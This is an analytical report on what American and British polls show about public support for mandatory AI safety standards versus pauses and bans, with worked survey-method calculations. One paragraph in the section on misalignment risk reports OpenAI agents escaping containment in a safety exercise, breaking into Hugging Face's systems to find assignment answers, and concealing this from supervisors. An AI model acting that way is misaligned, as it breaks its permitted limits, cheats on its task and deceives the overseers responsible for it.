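# Public Support for Mandatory AI Standards and for AI Bans: What the Polls Measure

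## What are people being asked to choose between?

Pollsters now regularly ask the public how governments should control the most advanced artificial intelligence (AI) systems. Most of these polls are American. Large majorities repeatedly favor binding safety rules for AI companies, and in many polls a majority also wants a pause or a ban on building more powerful systems. These results seem hard to reconcile because a company can keep building under safety rules but not under a ban. Whether they conflict depends on which policies the polls offered respondents, and the labels "pause" and "ban" don't reliably show what those policies were.

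### From an open letter to a bill

The demand for a halt reached a wide public in March 2023 through *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), an open letter from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on extreme risks from technology. The signatories, eventually more than 31,000, called on all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 (then OpenAI's newest model) for at least six months. Laboratories and outside experts would use the time to write shared safety protocols. The signatories wanted governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories did not act quickly. No major AI company complied, as O'Brien reported in *Prince Harry, Meghan Markle join with Steve Bannon and Steve Wozniak* (2025), and the most prominent signatory, Elon Musk, was quietly founding his own AI company.

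In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute tried again, with a narrower target and no set time limit. Its *Statement on Superintelligence* calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence, meaning AI that would exceed human ability across nearly all intellectual tasks. The prohibition would stay until there is "broad scientific consensus" that developers will proceed safely and controllably, and "strong public buy-in". The second condition makes public opinion part of the policy, and the institute released a national poll alongside the statement. As Hardin (2026) describes it in *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition*, one of the views that the institute put to the public was close to the first condition of the policy it campaigns for.

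Senator Bernie Sanders of Vermont brought the idea to Congress. In March 2026 he introduced a bill, the U.S. Senate's *To impose a moratorium on the construction of new data centers* (2026), that would stop construction until Congress passes a law to protect the public from AI's dangers. On 3 September he and Representative Greg Casar of Texas announced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which they introduced on 23 September. Sanders was the first prominent American politician to call for an outright ban on superintelligence, according to Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI*. Pollsters have since asked the public about the bill itself.

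The bill combines a permanent ban on superintelligence with a temporary pause. How much the ban covers depends on how superintelligence is defined. In the sponsors' summary, Sanders and Casar's *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, a system counts if it can match or exceed human performance across a broad range of tasks, could easily be modified to do so, or could plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity. In the text as introduced, the first criterion is beating humans in most domains or tasks, according to Stan (2026), in *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators*. Both thresholds are lower than the one in the 2025 statement, whose preamble describes AI that can significantly outperform all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said the model his company released on the day of the announcement might already qualify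 as artificial general intelligence, a loose term for AI of roughly human breadth. Under the summary's wider definition, the systems the bill would forbid may therefore be closer to existing products than the word "superintelligence" suggests.

The pause would cover "advanced" systems, those trained with 10^25 or more computing operations. It would begin immediately and end once a new Department of Artificial Intelligence is fully staffed and has set clear rules, Stan reports. A company would then need a charter from the department. It would also have to submit its plans before development and get final approval before public release, Roll Call reported in *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026). Violators could face up to 20 years in prison.

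The bill is unlikely to pass the Republican-controlled Congress, according to Fortune's *‘It doesn’t take a genius to say, 'slow it down''* (2026), and it divides people who worry about AI. Casar told reporters that some critics, including some in the tech industry, object to a domestic pause without an international agreement. Brendan Steinhauser, who heads the advocacy group Alliance for Secure AI, credited the sponsors with taking superintelligence seriously but wanted "a more measured approach". A voter who likes the approval system but dislikes the permanent ban has no good way to answer a question about the bill as a whole. Survey researchers call this a double-barrelled question because it asks about two things but allows only one answer.

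### From no regulation to a permanent ban

Pollsters test policies ranging from no rules to a permanent ban. *AI Toplines* (2026), the full questionnaire of a June 2026 poll by the AI Policy Institute, an American research and polling group, covers most of that range, and the proposals above cover the rest.

| Policy | What it would mean for a company | Where it appears |
|---|---|---|
| No regulation | It faces no added rules; users answer for illegal acts | "No regulation" option, AI Policy Institute |
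| Voluntary testing | It may let government experts test a model before release, or decline | "Voluntary review" option, AI Policy Institute |
| Mandatory standards | It can keep developing but must meet binding safety and security requirements | "Regulatory guardrails" option, AI Policy Institute |
| Pre-release approval | It needs a government decision before it can release a model | Sanders-Casar bill, once the pause ends |
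| Conditional moratorium | It cannot build systems above a set level until a stated condition holds | "Ban" option, AI Policy Institute; 2025 statement; Sanders-Casar pause |
| Permanent ban | It can never build superintelligence | Sanders-Casar bill |

Some proposals do not fit into one row. The AI Policy Institute also offered respondents a "required review", under which companies would have to submit their most advanced models for government safety review before release. The wording leaves unclear whether the government could then refuse to allow the release. If it could, the option is pre-release approval; otherwise, it is a mandatory standard with a government examiner. Common Dreams reported on a milder proposal, the Stop Rogue AI Act, which two House members introduced on the day of the Sanders-Casar announcement. Under that bill, the federal standards agency would publish voluntary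 guidelines for the safe use of AI agents (systems that carry out tasks on their own).

The order of the table is also only approximate, because a prohibition can be strict in how long it lasts or in how much it covers. The AI Policy Institute's temporary "ban" would make it illegal to build any system more powerful than today's. A permanent ban on superintelligence would let companies keep improving their products up to whatever limit Congress set. The temporary ban could easily be the stricter of the two for a company planning next year's model.

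It is also unclear which proposals should be called bans. The AI Policy Institute labels its option "Ban", but the text makes building more powerful systems illegal only "for the time being", until research proves them safe. *The AI Safety Majority* (2026), the institute's report on the same poll, calls this option "an outright ban" and also describes it as explicitly temporary. The 2025 statement has been given different names too. O'Brien called it a ban, while the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter 65* called it a moratorium. Stuart Russell, a Berkeley computer scientist who signed it, rejected both words and said it was "simply a proposal to require adequate safety measures".

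Russell has a point, because a standard that nobody can yet meet stops development as surely as a moratorium does, and a moratorium with an easy condition soon becomes ordinary regulation. The two policies differ in what companies may do while the evidence is missing. Mandatory standards, as pollsters usually describe them, let companies keep building as long as they take precautions, while a conditional moratorium makes them wait.

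How long a pause lasts depends on the condition for ending it. The 2023 letter set a minimum of six months. The Sanders-Casar pause would end when a department has staff and rules, which Congress and an administration could bring about. The AI Policy Institute's version would end with proof of safety, and the 2025 statement's with scientific consensus and public consent, but no one can say when either would happen. Respondents who hear "until research proves these systems safe" may picture two years or fifty. All four are conditional moratoriums, whatever they are called. The superintelligence clause of the Sanders-Casar bill is the only permanent ban among these proposals, because it has no stated condition for ending.

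### Misalignment, misuse and lost jobs

People can want any of these policies for different reasons. One is misalignment risk, the danger that an AI system pursues goals its makers did not intend and resists correction. In an incident that came to light in July 2026, for example, over a thousand OpenAI agents escaped containment during a safety exercise and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, to find answers to their assignment. According to Axios, the agents tried to hide what they were doing and acknowledged to one another that they were violating their supervisors' instructions. The supervisors had set the assignment, but nobody had told the agents to attack another company for the answers or to conceal their actions. *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, from the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders, reports that OpenAI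 took nearly two weeks to discover the breach.

Misuse differs from misalignment in that the harmful aim comes from a person. For example, someone who wants to make a biological weapon asks an AI system for help, and the system does what the user wants. Yoshua Bengio, one of the scientists behind modern AI and a signatory of the 2025 statement, made the same distinction when he called for systems incapable of harming people "whether through misalignment or malicious use". Job loss can happen without either, when a system works as its maker and buyer hoped and the buyer then needs fewer employees.

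The campaign texts mention these worries side by side. The 2023 letter includes separate questions about automating away all the jobs and losing control of civilization, and the preamble to the 2025 statement lists concerns ranging from economic obsolescence to extinction. A signature therefore reveals little about which danger motivated the signer. The AI Policy Institute's guardrails option also combines dangers. It would require companies to prevent both the use of AI to create bioweapons (misuse) and AI's evasion of human control (misalignment), so it would attract people who fear only misuse as well as people who fear only misalignment.

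### How to read an AI poll

Some pollsters report results for all adults, and others for likely voters, meaning the people they expect to vote. Likely voters in the United States are older on average than adults in general. This could affect the results, because the share of people more concerned than excited about AI rose steeply with age in the June 2026 poll.

Pollsters also find their respondents in different ways. For a probability panel, they draw people at random from the population, so everyone has a known chance of selection. An opt-in panel is made up of volunteers a company has recruited online. The AI Policy Institute used opt-in panels to reach 1,007 likely voters over two days. It then weighted the answers, counting some people more and others less, until the sample matched its targets for gender, race and ethnicity, education, age and 2024 presidential vote. It also gave less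 weight to people who failed attention checks.

Weighting can greatly change how much one person's answers count. The AI Policy Institute toplines list 823 respondents, about 82% of the sample, for a question asked only of people who had voted in 2024. After weighting, voters make up 95% of the sample. If 823 is an unweighted count, each nonvoter counted for roughly a quarter as much as an average respondent.

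This has a price in precision, and the margin of error shows it. The margin is the range within which chance alone would leave the result, usually at 95% confidence. Under simple random sampling, where everyone has the same chance of selection and the same weight, the margin for a result near 50% is

1.96 × √(0.5 × 0.5 / n)

For a simple random sample of 1,007 people, the margin of error would be ±3.09 percentage points. The institute reports ±4.2. The difference reflects the design effect, the factor by which weighting and sample design inflate the variance of a poll's estimates. The institute does not report a design effect, but its margin implies one of (4.2 / 3.09)², or about 1.85, because the margin grows with the square root of the variance. Dividing 1,007 by 1.85 gives an effective sample of about 540, which means the poll is about as precise as a simple random sample of that size.

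The ±4.2-point margin of error applies to a single percentage in the full sample. The margin on one option's lead over another in the same question is up to twice as wide, because a point that one option gains is often a point the other loses. Margins are also wider for subgroups. For the roughly 339 Republicans in the poll, the margin on a single percentage is about ±7 points, assuming the same design effect.

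A poll's margin of error does not account for differences between people who volunteer for surveys and people who don't. The AI Policy Institute defends its polls by citing a 2023 test in which the polling company YouGov repeated a set of the institute's questions word for word and got very similar results. This is decent evidence that the institute's panels are not unusual, but YouGov also relies on volunteers, so the test could not detect a bias that volunteers in general share.

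In a single-proposal question, respondents support or oppose one policy, with no alternative offered. Agree/disagree statements are similar, and are open to acquiescence, the tendency to agree with a statement whatever it says. One of the AI Policy Institute's statements was that companies should not build AI smarter than humans until they can demonstrate control over it. This is in substance a conditional moratorium, though the statement contains neither "ban" nor "pause". In a forced choice, respondents must pick one of two or more policies, usually with "not sure" as another option. A voter who would prefer either mandatory standards or a moratorium to nothing can honestly say yes to both when asked about each separately, but can pick only one in a forced choice between them.

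## Do people choose standards or a ban when they must pick one?

American voters asked to choose between mandatory standards and a ban pick standards by about three to one. The most direct evidence is the AI Policy Institute's June 2026 survey, in which 1,007 likely voters from opt-in web panels compared three policies, two at a time, and could answer "not sure".

Under "no regulation", only users would be responsible for illegal acts. "Regulatory guardrails" would require companies to meet safety and security standards, including protections against people using AI to create bioweapons and against AI evading human control. The "ban" would forbid AI more powerful than today's systems until research proved it safe.

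| Pairing | All | Democrats | Republicans | Independents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standards over no regulation | 78–8 | 82–7 | 77–9 | 74–8 |
| Standards over a ban | 66–21 | 64–26 | 69–18 | 66–19 |
| Ban over no regulation | 63–17 | 73–11 | 56–24 | 60–17 |

Each cell gives the percentages for the two options, winner first. The remaining respondents were not sure.

### How voters rank the three policies

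Standards beat both a ban and no regulation in one-to-one contests, which makes them what voting theorists call a Condorcet winner. The ban also beats no regulation. The order is the same among Democrats, Republicans and independents, and sampling error can't explain it. Standards lead the ban by 45 points, with a margin of error of about ±7 points on that lead, based on the design effect implied by the institute's own margin of error.

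The parties differ most when the choice is between a ban and no regulation. Democrats chose the ban 17 points more often than Republicans, a gap well beyond what chance would produce in groups of this size. Even so, more than twice as many Republicans chose to make more powerful AI illegal as chose to leave it unregulated. When the alternative was standards, Democrats chose the ban only 8 points more often, a gap that could be due to chance.

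Anyone whose first choice is the ban would pick it over standards, so the pairings also imply that at most 21% of respondents ranked it first, with a sampling error of about 3 points either way. Even if all of the 13% who were not sure leaned toward the ban, its share would reach only 34%.

How, then, did the ban get 63% against no regulation? Most of that support came from people who did not choose it when they could have standards:

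63% − 21% = 42%

At least 42% of respondents chose the ban over no regulation but did not choose it over standards. That is two-thirds of everyone who chose the ban over no regulation. The 42% figure assumes that everyone who chose the ban over standards also chose it over no regulation; if some did not, the share is higher. Some of these respondents may have answered "not sure" when the choice was between the ban and standards, but no more than 13% of the sample did so. At least 29% therefore chose the ban over no regulation and standards over the ban.

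This count of switchers is valid only if the same people answered both questions, which is likely but not certain. The toplines list separate sample sizes only for questions asked of part of the sample, such as 2024 vote choice, and list none for these pairings. The AI Policy Institute's web summary also labels the forced-choice charts with the full 1,007 respondents. However, its full report mentions split-sample experiments, in which random parts of the sample see different questions, and connects them with a group of items that includes the choice between standards and no regulation.

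The conclusion would hold even if different random groups had answered the two ban questions. Nobody could then have switched between them, but the same subtraction would still estimate, less precisely, how many likely voters would choose the ban in one situation and not in the other.

If we assume respondents see standards as lying between no regulation and a ban, the figures also show what the people in the middle would choose without standards. Anyone who picks the ban or no regulation over standards would then also pick it over the other one. That makes the ban the first choice of 21% of respondents and no regulation the first choice of 8%. The other 71% either prefer standards or haven't decided. Without standards, 42 of those 71 points would go to the ban and 9 to no regulation, with about 20 unsure.

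The AI Policy Institute writes that support for the ban "reads like a refusal of the unregulated alternative more than a call for prohibition". That is a fair reading of two-thirds of that support. Still, people who disliked both options could have said they were not sure, and most respondents instead chose to make further progress illegal until someone proves it safe. The 66–21 result therefore gives little support to a politician who opposes both standards and a moratorium, since the public's second choice is stricter than its first.

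It would be just as wrong to treat the 63% as a majority for the ban when standards are also an option. In the third pairing, Congress can pass a moratorium but not safety rules, and it is hard to see how that would happen.

### The ban was a conditional moratorium

In its chart, the institute calls the alternative to mandatory standards "an outright ban", but the option in the survey was a conditional moratorium. The survey therefore provides no evidence on how many people would prefer standards to a permanent ban.

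A permanent ban on superintelligence would not necessarily get less support than the institute's temporary moratorium, because it would allow many of the products that the moratorium would stop. Someone could reasonably choose standards over the moratorium because they want next year's models, and still want a law against building AI that exceeds humans at nearly everything.

Respondents may also have had very different ideas of how long it would take to prove safety, and some may have doubted that it could ever be proven. The 21% figure combines people who understood the option in these different ways. It is a reasonable estimate of first-choice support for a broad halt with an uncertain end, but it doesn't reliably measure support for the narrower prohibitions that campaigners propose.

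### Did the wording help standards win?

The decisive pairing does not give respondents equal reasons to choose each option. The guardrails option lists bioweapons and AI that evades human control as dangers it would address, while the ban option lists none. The ban's only stated purpose is to wait for proof of safety, so respondents have to think of what might be unsafe themselves.

This probably tilts the result toward standards. A person who had never thought about AI and bioweapons would learn of the danger from the option that offers to prevent it. Because the text attaches the examples to guardrails, a worried reader can respond by choosing guardrails. The effect could in principle go the other way, since frightening examples might push some people toward the strongest policy available.

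A less obvious problem is that the wording implies guardrails can work, since it states that models "would have to incorporate" protections that keep AI from evading human control. If companies can meet that requirement while they keep building, a moratorium adds little safety and has large downsides. But many supporters of a moratorium want it because they think nobody yet knows how to meet the requirement. Respondents who took the description at face value were choosing between a policy that prevents disaster while letting progress continue and one that only stops progress. A ban supporter would want respondents to be told that experts disagree about whether the guardrails would work.

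Supporters of standards can also object to the wording, though their complaint is smaller. The ban option is worded as a guarantee that stronger systems would be safe before anyone could build them, and it omits the drawbacks of waiting, such as delayed medical research or falling behind China. The guardrails option omits its drawbacks too, so the omissions may roughly cancel out. The named dangers still create an imbalance because they appear in only one option.

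The AI Policy Institute describes its questionnaire as balanced. Its staff wrote and reviewed the questions internally, and its methodology section lists "neutral ordering, balanced framing, and no advocacy-push items". The institute also reports that most policy questions paired each option with its strongest objection and named the relevant risks and costs, including slower innovation. Many items did so, such as a question about government testing in which respondents read that critics fear it would slow American AI development. The three pairings offer a competing option but no such arguments, even though the institute introduces them as questions that presented regulation "with the counterargument attached".

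The order of the options might matter too. In the toplines, guardrails are always Option B, and the ban is Option B when it wins and Option A when it loses. "Neutral ordering" could mean that the institute shuffled the options for individual respondents, but the toplines contain no note of this. A fixed order probably would not have raised support for the winning options much, because people who read a list on a screen tend, if anything, to favor the first option.

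None of this is likely to have reversed the result. Standards led the ban 66% to 21%, so the wording would have to have moved at least 23 of every 100 respondents from the ban to standards to hide a lead for the ban. That would be a very large effect for a list of two dangers. A smaller effect is plausible and would matter for the estimate of first-choice support. If fairer wording moved 8 of every 100 respondents from standards to the ban, support would be 58% for standards and 29% for the ban. A split-ballot experiment could measure the effect by attaching the dangers to both options for some respondents and to neither for others.

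### The same contest over data centers

The institute asked a similar three-way question about building data centers in the respondent's own community. Data centers house the computers used to develop and run AI. Respondents could choose to let companies build with no AI-specific rules, to allow no new data centers, or to let companies build but put guardrails on the AI systems. These guardrails could include safety, security and transparency requirements, as well as help for workers, such as retraining.

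Respondents chose a local ban over unregulated data centers by 57% to 21%, but chose data centers with guardrails over the ban by 47% to 38%. Respondents also chose guardrails over the unregulated option by 73% to 6%. The ban was worded the same way each time, so its support fell 19 points because the alternative changed, unless the order of the options also played a part.

Working out the rankings as before makes the two topics easier to compare. The figures again depend on respondents treating the regulated option as the middle one.

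| Share of respondents | More powerful AI | Local data centers |
|---|---|---|
| Would choose a ban over guardrails | 21% | 38% |
| Would choose no rules over guardrails | 8% | 6% |
| In the middle, and would take a ban over no rules | 42% | 19% |
| In the middle, and would take no rules over a ban | 9% | 15% |
| In the middle, and unsure between those two | about 20% | about 22% |

Opposition to data centers is firmer than opposition to more powerful AI. When respondents could choose guardrails instead, the local ban on data centers kept two-thirds of its support, while the ban on more powerful AI kept only one-third. One likely reason is that rules for AI systems do not address the electricity or land a data center uses. Even the offer of worker retraining did not persuade most of these opponents.

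If regulation were not an option, the people in the middle would choose a ban on developing more powerful AI over no rules by more than four to one, but they are almost evenly split between keeping data centers out of their town and allowing them without rules. This is some evidence that respondents were not simply choosing whatever sounded most cautious.

Guardrails led the local ban by nine points, only just outside a margin of error of about ±8, so this lead is much less secure than the one in the AI pairing. Democrats split evenly, 44% to 44%, and independents were nearly even, with 42% for guardrails and 41% for the ban. Most of the lead came from Republicans, who favored guardrails 54% to 29%.

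The AI Policy Institute overstates the agreement when it writes that 72% of Democrats and 76% of Republicans "accept" a local data center with guardrails. Those figures come from a choice between data centers with guardrails and unregulated ones, with no option to reject both. When respondents could reject a data center, 44% of Democrats and 54% of Republicans chose the version with guardrails. Reading 63% as a majority for a ban on more powerful AI is the same mistake, because that figure also depends on leaving out an option that many respondents would have preferred.

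### What changed after January 2025

The institute had asked similar questions 17 months earlier, when it polled 1,228 people from 19 to 21 January 2025 for Transformer, a publication that covers AI policy. Transformer's *Americans overwhelmingly support AI safety mandates, new poll finds* reports that respondents preferred a ban on developing more powerful AI to no regulation by 48% to 18%.

By June 2026, 63% chose the ban and 17% chose no regulation, which had lost almost no support. The ban had gained 15 points, while the share of people who were unsure had fallen by about the same amount, from about 34% to 19%. Opinions about AI may have hardened as more people formed them, and those who had been undecided seem to have moved mainly toward the ban. But the two samples were separate, so individuals could also have moved in both directions.

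Support for the ban grew much more among Democrats than among Republicans. Between January 2025 and June 2026, it rose from 47% to 73% among Democrats and from 48% to 56% among Republicans. A plausible reason is that Democrats now associate unregulated AI with President Donald Trump. He took office on the second day of the earlier poll and has since resisted calls to slow AI development, according to Ortutay and Sanders's Associated Press article *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (2026). If so, part of the ban's gain reflects dislike of Trump and has little to do with AI.

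The 15-point change is too large to be due to chance alone, but differences between the two polls could account for some of it. Transformer describes the earlier respondents as Americans, while the later ones were likely voters. Its summary of the ban in the earlier poll also does not mention the time limit in the 2026 text, and a temporary ban is easier to accept than one that sounds permanent.

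The results for standards are even harder to compare because the 2025 option was stricter. Respondents preferred standards to no regulation by 73% to 7% in January 2025 and by 78% to 8% in 2026. Besides safety measures and security standards, the 2025 option required companies to get approval from a government board before deploying a model, and the board had to certify that they had properly accounted for extreme risks. The 2026 option dropped the board, so the five-point increase could reflect a milder proposal, a more worried public or the difference between the samples. The 2025 poll does show that the public can also prefer a strict form of regulation to no regulation by about ten to one, with 74% support in each party.

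Transformer reports no January 2025 result for a direct choice between standards and the ban, so it is unclear what drove the ban's rise from 48% to 63%. The rise could have come from people whose first choice is now a ban, or entirely from people whose first choice is standards but who have become more afraid of having no rules.

### When "slow down" is also on the list

A forced choice between two policies leaves out anything in between. In September 2026, Quinnipiac University offered adults four options for the pace of AI development and asked which came closest to their view of what American AI companies should do. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports that 30% chose stopping the development of powerful AI systems until their safety can be evaluated, and 47% chose slowing down. The remaining 23% chose one of the other two options or did not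 answer.

Stopping is again a minority view, although 30% is more than the 21% who chose the institute's ban. The gap may reflect differences between the polls rather than growing support for a halt over the summer. The Quinnipiac University Poll question set an easier condition, because researchers may be able to evaluate a system's safety long before they can prove it. It also concerned what companies should do, so respondents could favor stopping without supporting a legal ban. The poll also covered all adults. However, it was taken after the news that OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face, which may well have made some people more cautious.

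This list could have understated support for a halt, because people often avoid the ends of a scale and stopping was at one end. The institute's pairings had no middle option, but their uneven descriptions of danger could also have understated it. Still, both surveys would have to be far off to hide a majority whose first choice is to stop.

Quinnipiac also asked about standards on their own. In the Quinnipiac University Poll, 86% supported requiring AI companies to meet independent safety standards even if this slows development, and 9% opposed it. Support was very high even though this proposal included a drawback, unlike the guardrails in the institute's pairings.

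Many people who wanted to stop must have supported the standards as well. If everyone answered both questions, the overlap is at least

86% + 30% − 100% = 16%

More than half of the 30% who wanted companies to stop also supported safety standards. The two answers can be consistent, since a person can want a halt now and binding standards afterward. The 86% who supported standards therefore can't be counted as opponents of a moratorium, even though their share is nearly three times the share who chose to stop.

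The 47% are harder to classify as supporters of standards or of a ban, because "slow down" doesn't specify a policy. It could mean a legal limit on computing power, a safety review that takes several months, or voluntary restraint. Few respondents probably had much faith in voluntary restraint, since 74% had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies. Independent standards that slow development would give the 47% both the regulation and the slower pace. They may see standards as the way to slow down, and the institute's 66% may include many of them.

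The separate figures for each option are more useful than combined totals, because totals from the same answers can support opposite headlines. Together, the two restrictive options show that 77% want companies to stop or slow down, which a campaign for a moratorium could report as overwhelming demand for a halt to the race. An AI company could report just as accurately that 70% did not choose to stop.

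CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026), published on 18 September, concluded, as Quinnipiac did, that Americans want to slow AI development but not stop it. Across three surveys with different questions, then, a halt is not most people's first choice.

Polls that ask only about the speed of AI development can't show whether people prefer safety standards or a moratorium, because supporters of either could answer "too fast". Ortutay and Sanders reported, for example, that in an October 2026 poll by the Associated Press and NORC, a research organization at the University of Chicago, 64% of adults thought AI was developing too fast, 27% thought the pace was about right and 8% thought it was too slow.

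## Why do other polls find majorities for a pause or a ban?

Pollsters who find a majority for a pause or a ban usually ask about that policy alone. Respondents have to supply the alternative themselves, and the obvious one is the current situation, which in the United States is very little federal regulation of AI. A large share of the people in these majorities seem to prefer safety standards to a pause or a ban.

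### Accepting a policy and preferring it

A question about a single proposal measures whether people accept it, meaning that they would rather have it than the status quo, while a forced choice measures whether they prefer it to a particular alternative.

The AI Policy Institute used both kinds of question in June 2026. Of its likely voters, 82% agreed that companies should not build AI smarter than humans until they can demonstrate control over it. Yet mandatory standards beat a ban by 66% to 21%. If everyone answered both questions, the share who agreed with the statement and also chose standards is at least

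82% + 66% − 100% = 48%

These people did not contradict themselves, because the statement concerned AI smarter than humans, while the ban would have stopped any AI more powerful than today's systems. They may also have read "demonstrate control" as describing what standards would require.

The institute's poll can also be used to predict roughly what single-proposal polls should find. If most people who hear one proposal compare it with having no rules, support for a pause or a ban should be near 63%, the share who chose the institute's ban over no regulation. In the four American single-proposal polls below, from 2025 and 2026, support ranges from 58% to 68%. This fits the explanation, though some of the match may be luck because the questions and samples differ.

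### The Future of Life Institute's two majorities

A 2025 poll for the Future of Life Institute asked the same people to judge regulation and a pause separately. The public affairs firm Bryson Gillette surveyed 2,000 American adults by text message and through an online panel between 29 September and 5 October. Bryson Gillette's *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025) gives a margin of error of ±2.2 points, which does not account for weighting.

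Respondents first read descriptions of two kinds of AI. "Expert-level" systems would perform as well as skilled human experts across a wide range of tasks, and "superhuman" systems would significantly exceed the best humans at virtually all cognitive tasks. The descriptions mentioned enormous benefits and extreme risks. Respondents rated a series of benefits as reasons to develop the technology and a series of risks as reasons not to.

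They also rated several approaches to advanced AI one by one. According to the Future of Life Institute's *The U.S. Public Wants Regulation (or Prohibition) of Expert‑Level and Superhuman AI* (2025), 73% supported "slow, heavily regulated" development and 64% supported an "immediate pause" until the technology is proven safe. Since the two figures add up to more than 100%, many people must have supported both:

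73% + 64% − 100% = 37%

That is the smallest possible overlap. The largest is 64%, which would mean that everyone who supported the pause also supported heavy regulation.

| Respondents who support | Smallest overlap | Largest overlap |
|---|---|---|
| Both policies | 37% | 64% |
| Heavy regulation only | 36% | 9% |
| A pause only | 27% | 0% |
| Neither | 0% | 27% |

The true overlap is probably closer to the right-hand column. Someone who supports only the pause would have to accept a halt but reject slow, heavily regulated development. Some people hold that view because they expect regulation to fail, but it is hard to believe they make up a quarter of the country.

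Knowing exactly how many people support both policies would still not show which one they would choose. Suppose 64% support both. The published percentages would fit equally well with regulation beating the pause by 73% to 0%, if everyone in that group preferred regulation, or with the pause winning by 64% to 9%, if they all preferred the pause.

In the full sample, heavy regulation had the most support, followed by regulation like that for pharmaceuticals and then regulation like that for software. The pause ranked below all three. Software-style regulation must therefore have had at least as much support as the pause, which means that at least 28% of respondents supported both. The two policies are very different, since most software reaches customers without government approval. Respondents who support both seem to want somebody to be in charge of AI and not to mind much how they do it.

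Bryson Gillette also asked respondents to pick one position on how each kind of AI should be developed, which is closer to a forced choice. For superhuman AI, 30% said it should never be developed, and another 34% said it should wait until there is scientific agreement that it is safe and controllable. Together these make 64%, the same figure as for the immediate pause, though from a different question. The firm classed 16% as ambiguous and 16% as "bought in" to development under current conditions. For expert-level AI, 17% said never and 40% said not until it is proven safe.

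### What the other questions joined together

In the summer of 2025, the survey company Verasight asked 1,509 American adults about a pause on AI systems that can outperform humans at most tasks. The question attributed the proposal to "some experts", and the pause would last "until stronger regulations are in place". Verasight's *A temporary pause on more powerful AI systems has broad support* (2025) reports that 67% were in favor, including 36% strongly, while 16% were opposed and 17% were not sure.

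That last condition ties the pause to regulation. People who mainly want safety standards have good reason to say yes, because a pause would put pressure on Congress to write them and would end once it had. People who want AI stopped for decades also have reason to say yes. The 67% includes both groups, and the question mentioned no drawback that might have separated them.

Data for Progress, a progressive polling firm, asked more than 1,300 likely voters about the Sanders-Casar proposal in September 2026. Common Dreams reported that 68% supported it and 25% opposed it, with support from 72% of Democrats, 70% of independents and third-party voters, and 63% of Republicans. Common Dreams does not give the exact wording, so it is unclear whether respondents knew that Sanders was behind the proposal, which could have considerably affected Republican support.

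This is a double-barrelled question about a temporary pause and a permanent ban. If people say yes only when they like both halves, each half has at least 68% support. But if some people who like the pause accept the ban to get it, support for the ban alone could be far lower. There is some reason to think it is, because 30% of respondents in the Future of Life Institute's survey a year earlier said that superhuman AI should never be developed. If that share had not changed, at least 38 of the 68 points would have come from people who accepted a permanent ban without holding that view themselves. A year of alarming news about AI has probably raised the share, but it would need to have more than doubled to account for the whole majority.

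Bryson Gillette polled on the subject again in late September 2026, surveying 1,000 registered voters. Mousicos (2026) reported in *Superintelligent AI Could Impact How US Citizens Vote Next Week* that 58% opposed companies building superintelligent AI, which the firm defined as AI smarter than humans at nearly everything. In the same survey, 61% thought humans would keep little or no control over such AI.

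The October report measured opposition to superintelligence, which is not the same as wanting it outlawed. Many people oppose gambling or cosmetic surgery but would leave both legal. The question also named companies, so some of the opposition could come from people who distrust the industry and would be happier with a public laboratory. It offered no condition such as proof of safety, which probably explains why 58% opposed superintelligence when only 30% had said "never" in the same firm's 2025 survey. That earlier survey had a separate answer for people who would accept superintelligence once it is proven safe. In the later one, they had to decide whether "oppose" was close enough to their view.

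#### The British polls

British majorities look much like the American ones. The campaign group ControlAI, which wants governments to prevent superintelligence, commissioned YouGov to survey 2,344 British adults on 16 and 17 January 2025. ControlAI's *2025 Poll Results* (2025) reports that 60% supported prohibiting AI that could become smarter than humans, 63% supported prohibiting AI that could improve itself recursively, and 75% supported prohibiting AI that could break out of its environment.

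Support for regulation was even higher, at 87% for a safety regime for AI development and 82% for mandatory testing of advanced models by the government's AI Safety Institute. At least 47% of respondents therefore supported both a safety regime and the prohibition of smarter-than-human AI. ControlAI also reports 73% support for "halting the quick development of superintelligence", 13 points more than for the more plainly worded prohibition. That phrase would suit people who want superintelligence built slowly as well as people who don't want it built.

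An earlier YouGov poll for the group, from October 2023, found that 60% wanted public policy to prevent superintelligent AI from emerging, according to ControlAI's *Poll Reveals British Voters Overwhelmingly Favour Regulation* (2023). The questions differ too much to show a trend, but there is no sign that British opinion moved far in the 15 months between the polls.

#### A ban scale with three bans in it

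Academic researchers often combine several questions into a scale, which reduces random error but can hide which policy people support. The Sentience Institute, a research nonprofit that studies attitudes toward digital minds and other nonhuman beings, surveyed 1,099 American adults between May and July 2023. Bullock, Pauketat and colleagues (2025), in *Public Opinion and The Rise of Digital Minds*, used the answers to build a measure of support for bans. They averaged three statements, each rated from 1 (strongly disagree) to 7 (strongly agree):

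| Respondents rated their support for | Average |
|---|---|
| Banning artificial general intelligence smarter than humans | 4.66 |
| A global ban on data centers large enough to train such AI | 4.64 |
| A global ban on developing sentience in robots and AI | 4.82 |

The ban on sentient AI is the most popular and has the least to do with safety. A person might oppose sentient machines on religious grounds, or because the machines could suffer, and have no view on how capable AI should become. Averaging the three items hides this difference, because someone who answers 7 on sentience and a neutral 4 on the other two scores 5, the same as someone who answers 5 to all three. None of the bans has a condition for ending it, so these items are closer to a permanent ban than the questions about a pause are.

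All three averages are slightly above the neutral point of 4, but an average can't show whether a majority agreed. Some of the excess may come from acquiescence, the habit of agreeing with survey statements whatever they say. The survey allows a rough check because it included one pair of opposite statements, "I support" and "I oppose" government regulation that slows AI down. Consistent answers to these would add up to 8, since a 6 on one should go with a 2 on the other. The averages were 4.90 and 3.40, which add up to 8.30, so acquiescence may have raised each by about 0.15 points. Subtracting that amount from the averages for the three bans would still leave them all above neutral.

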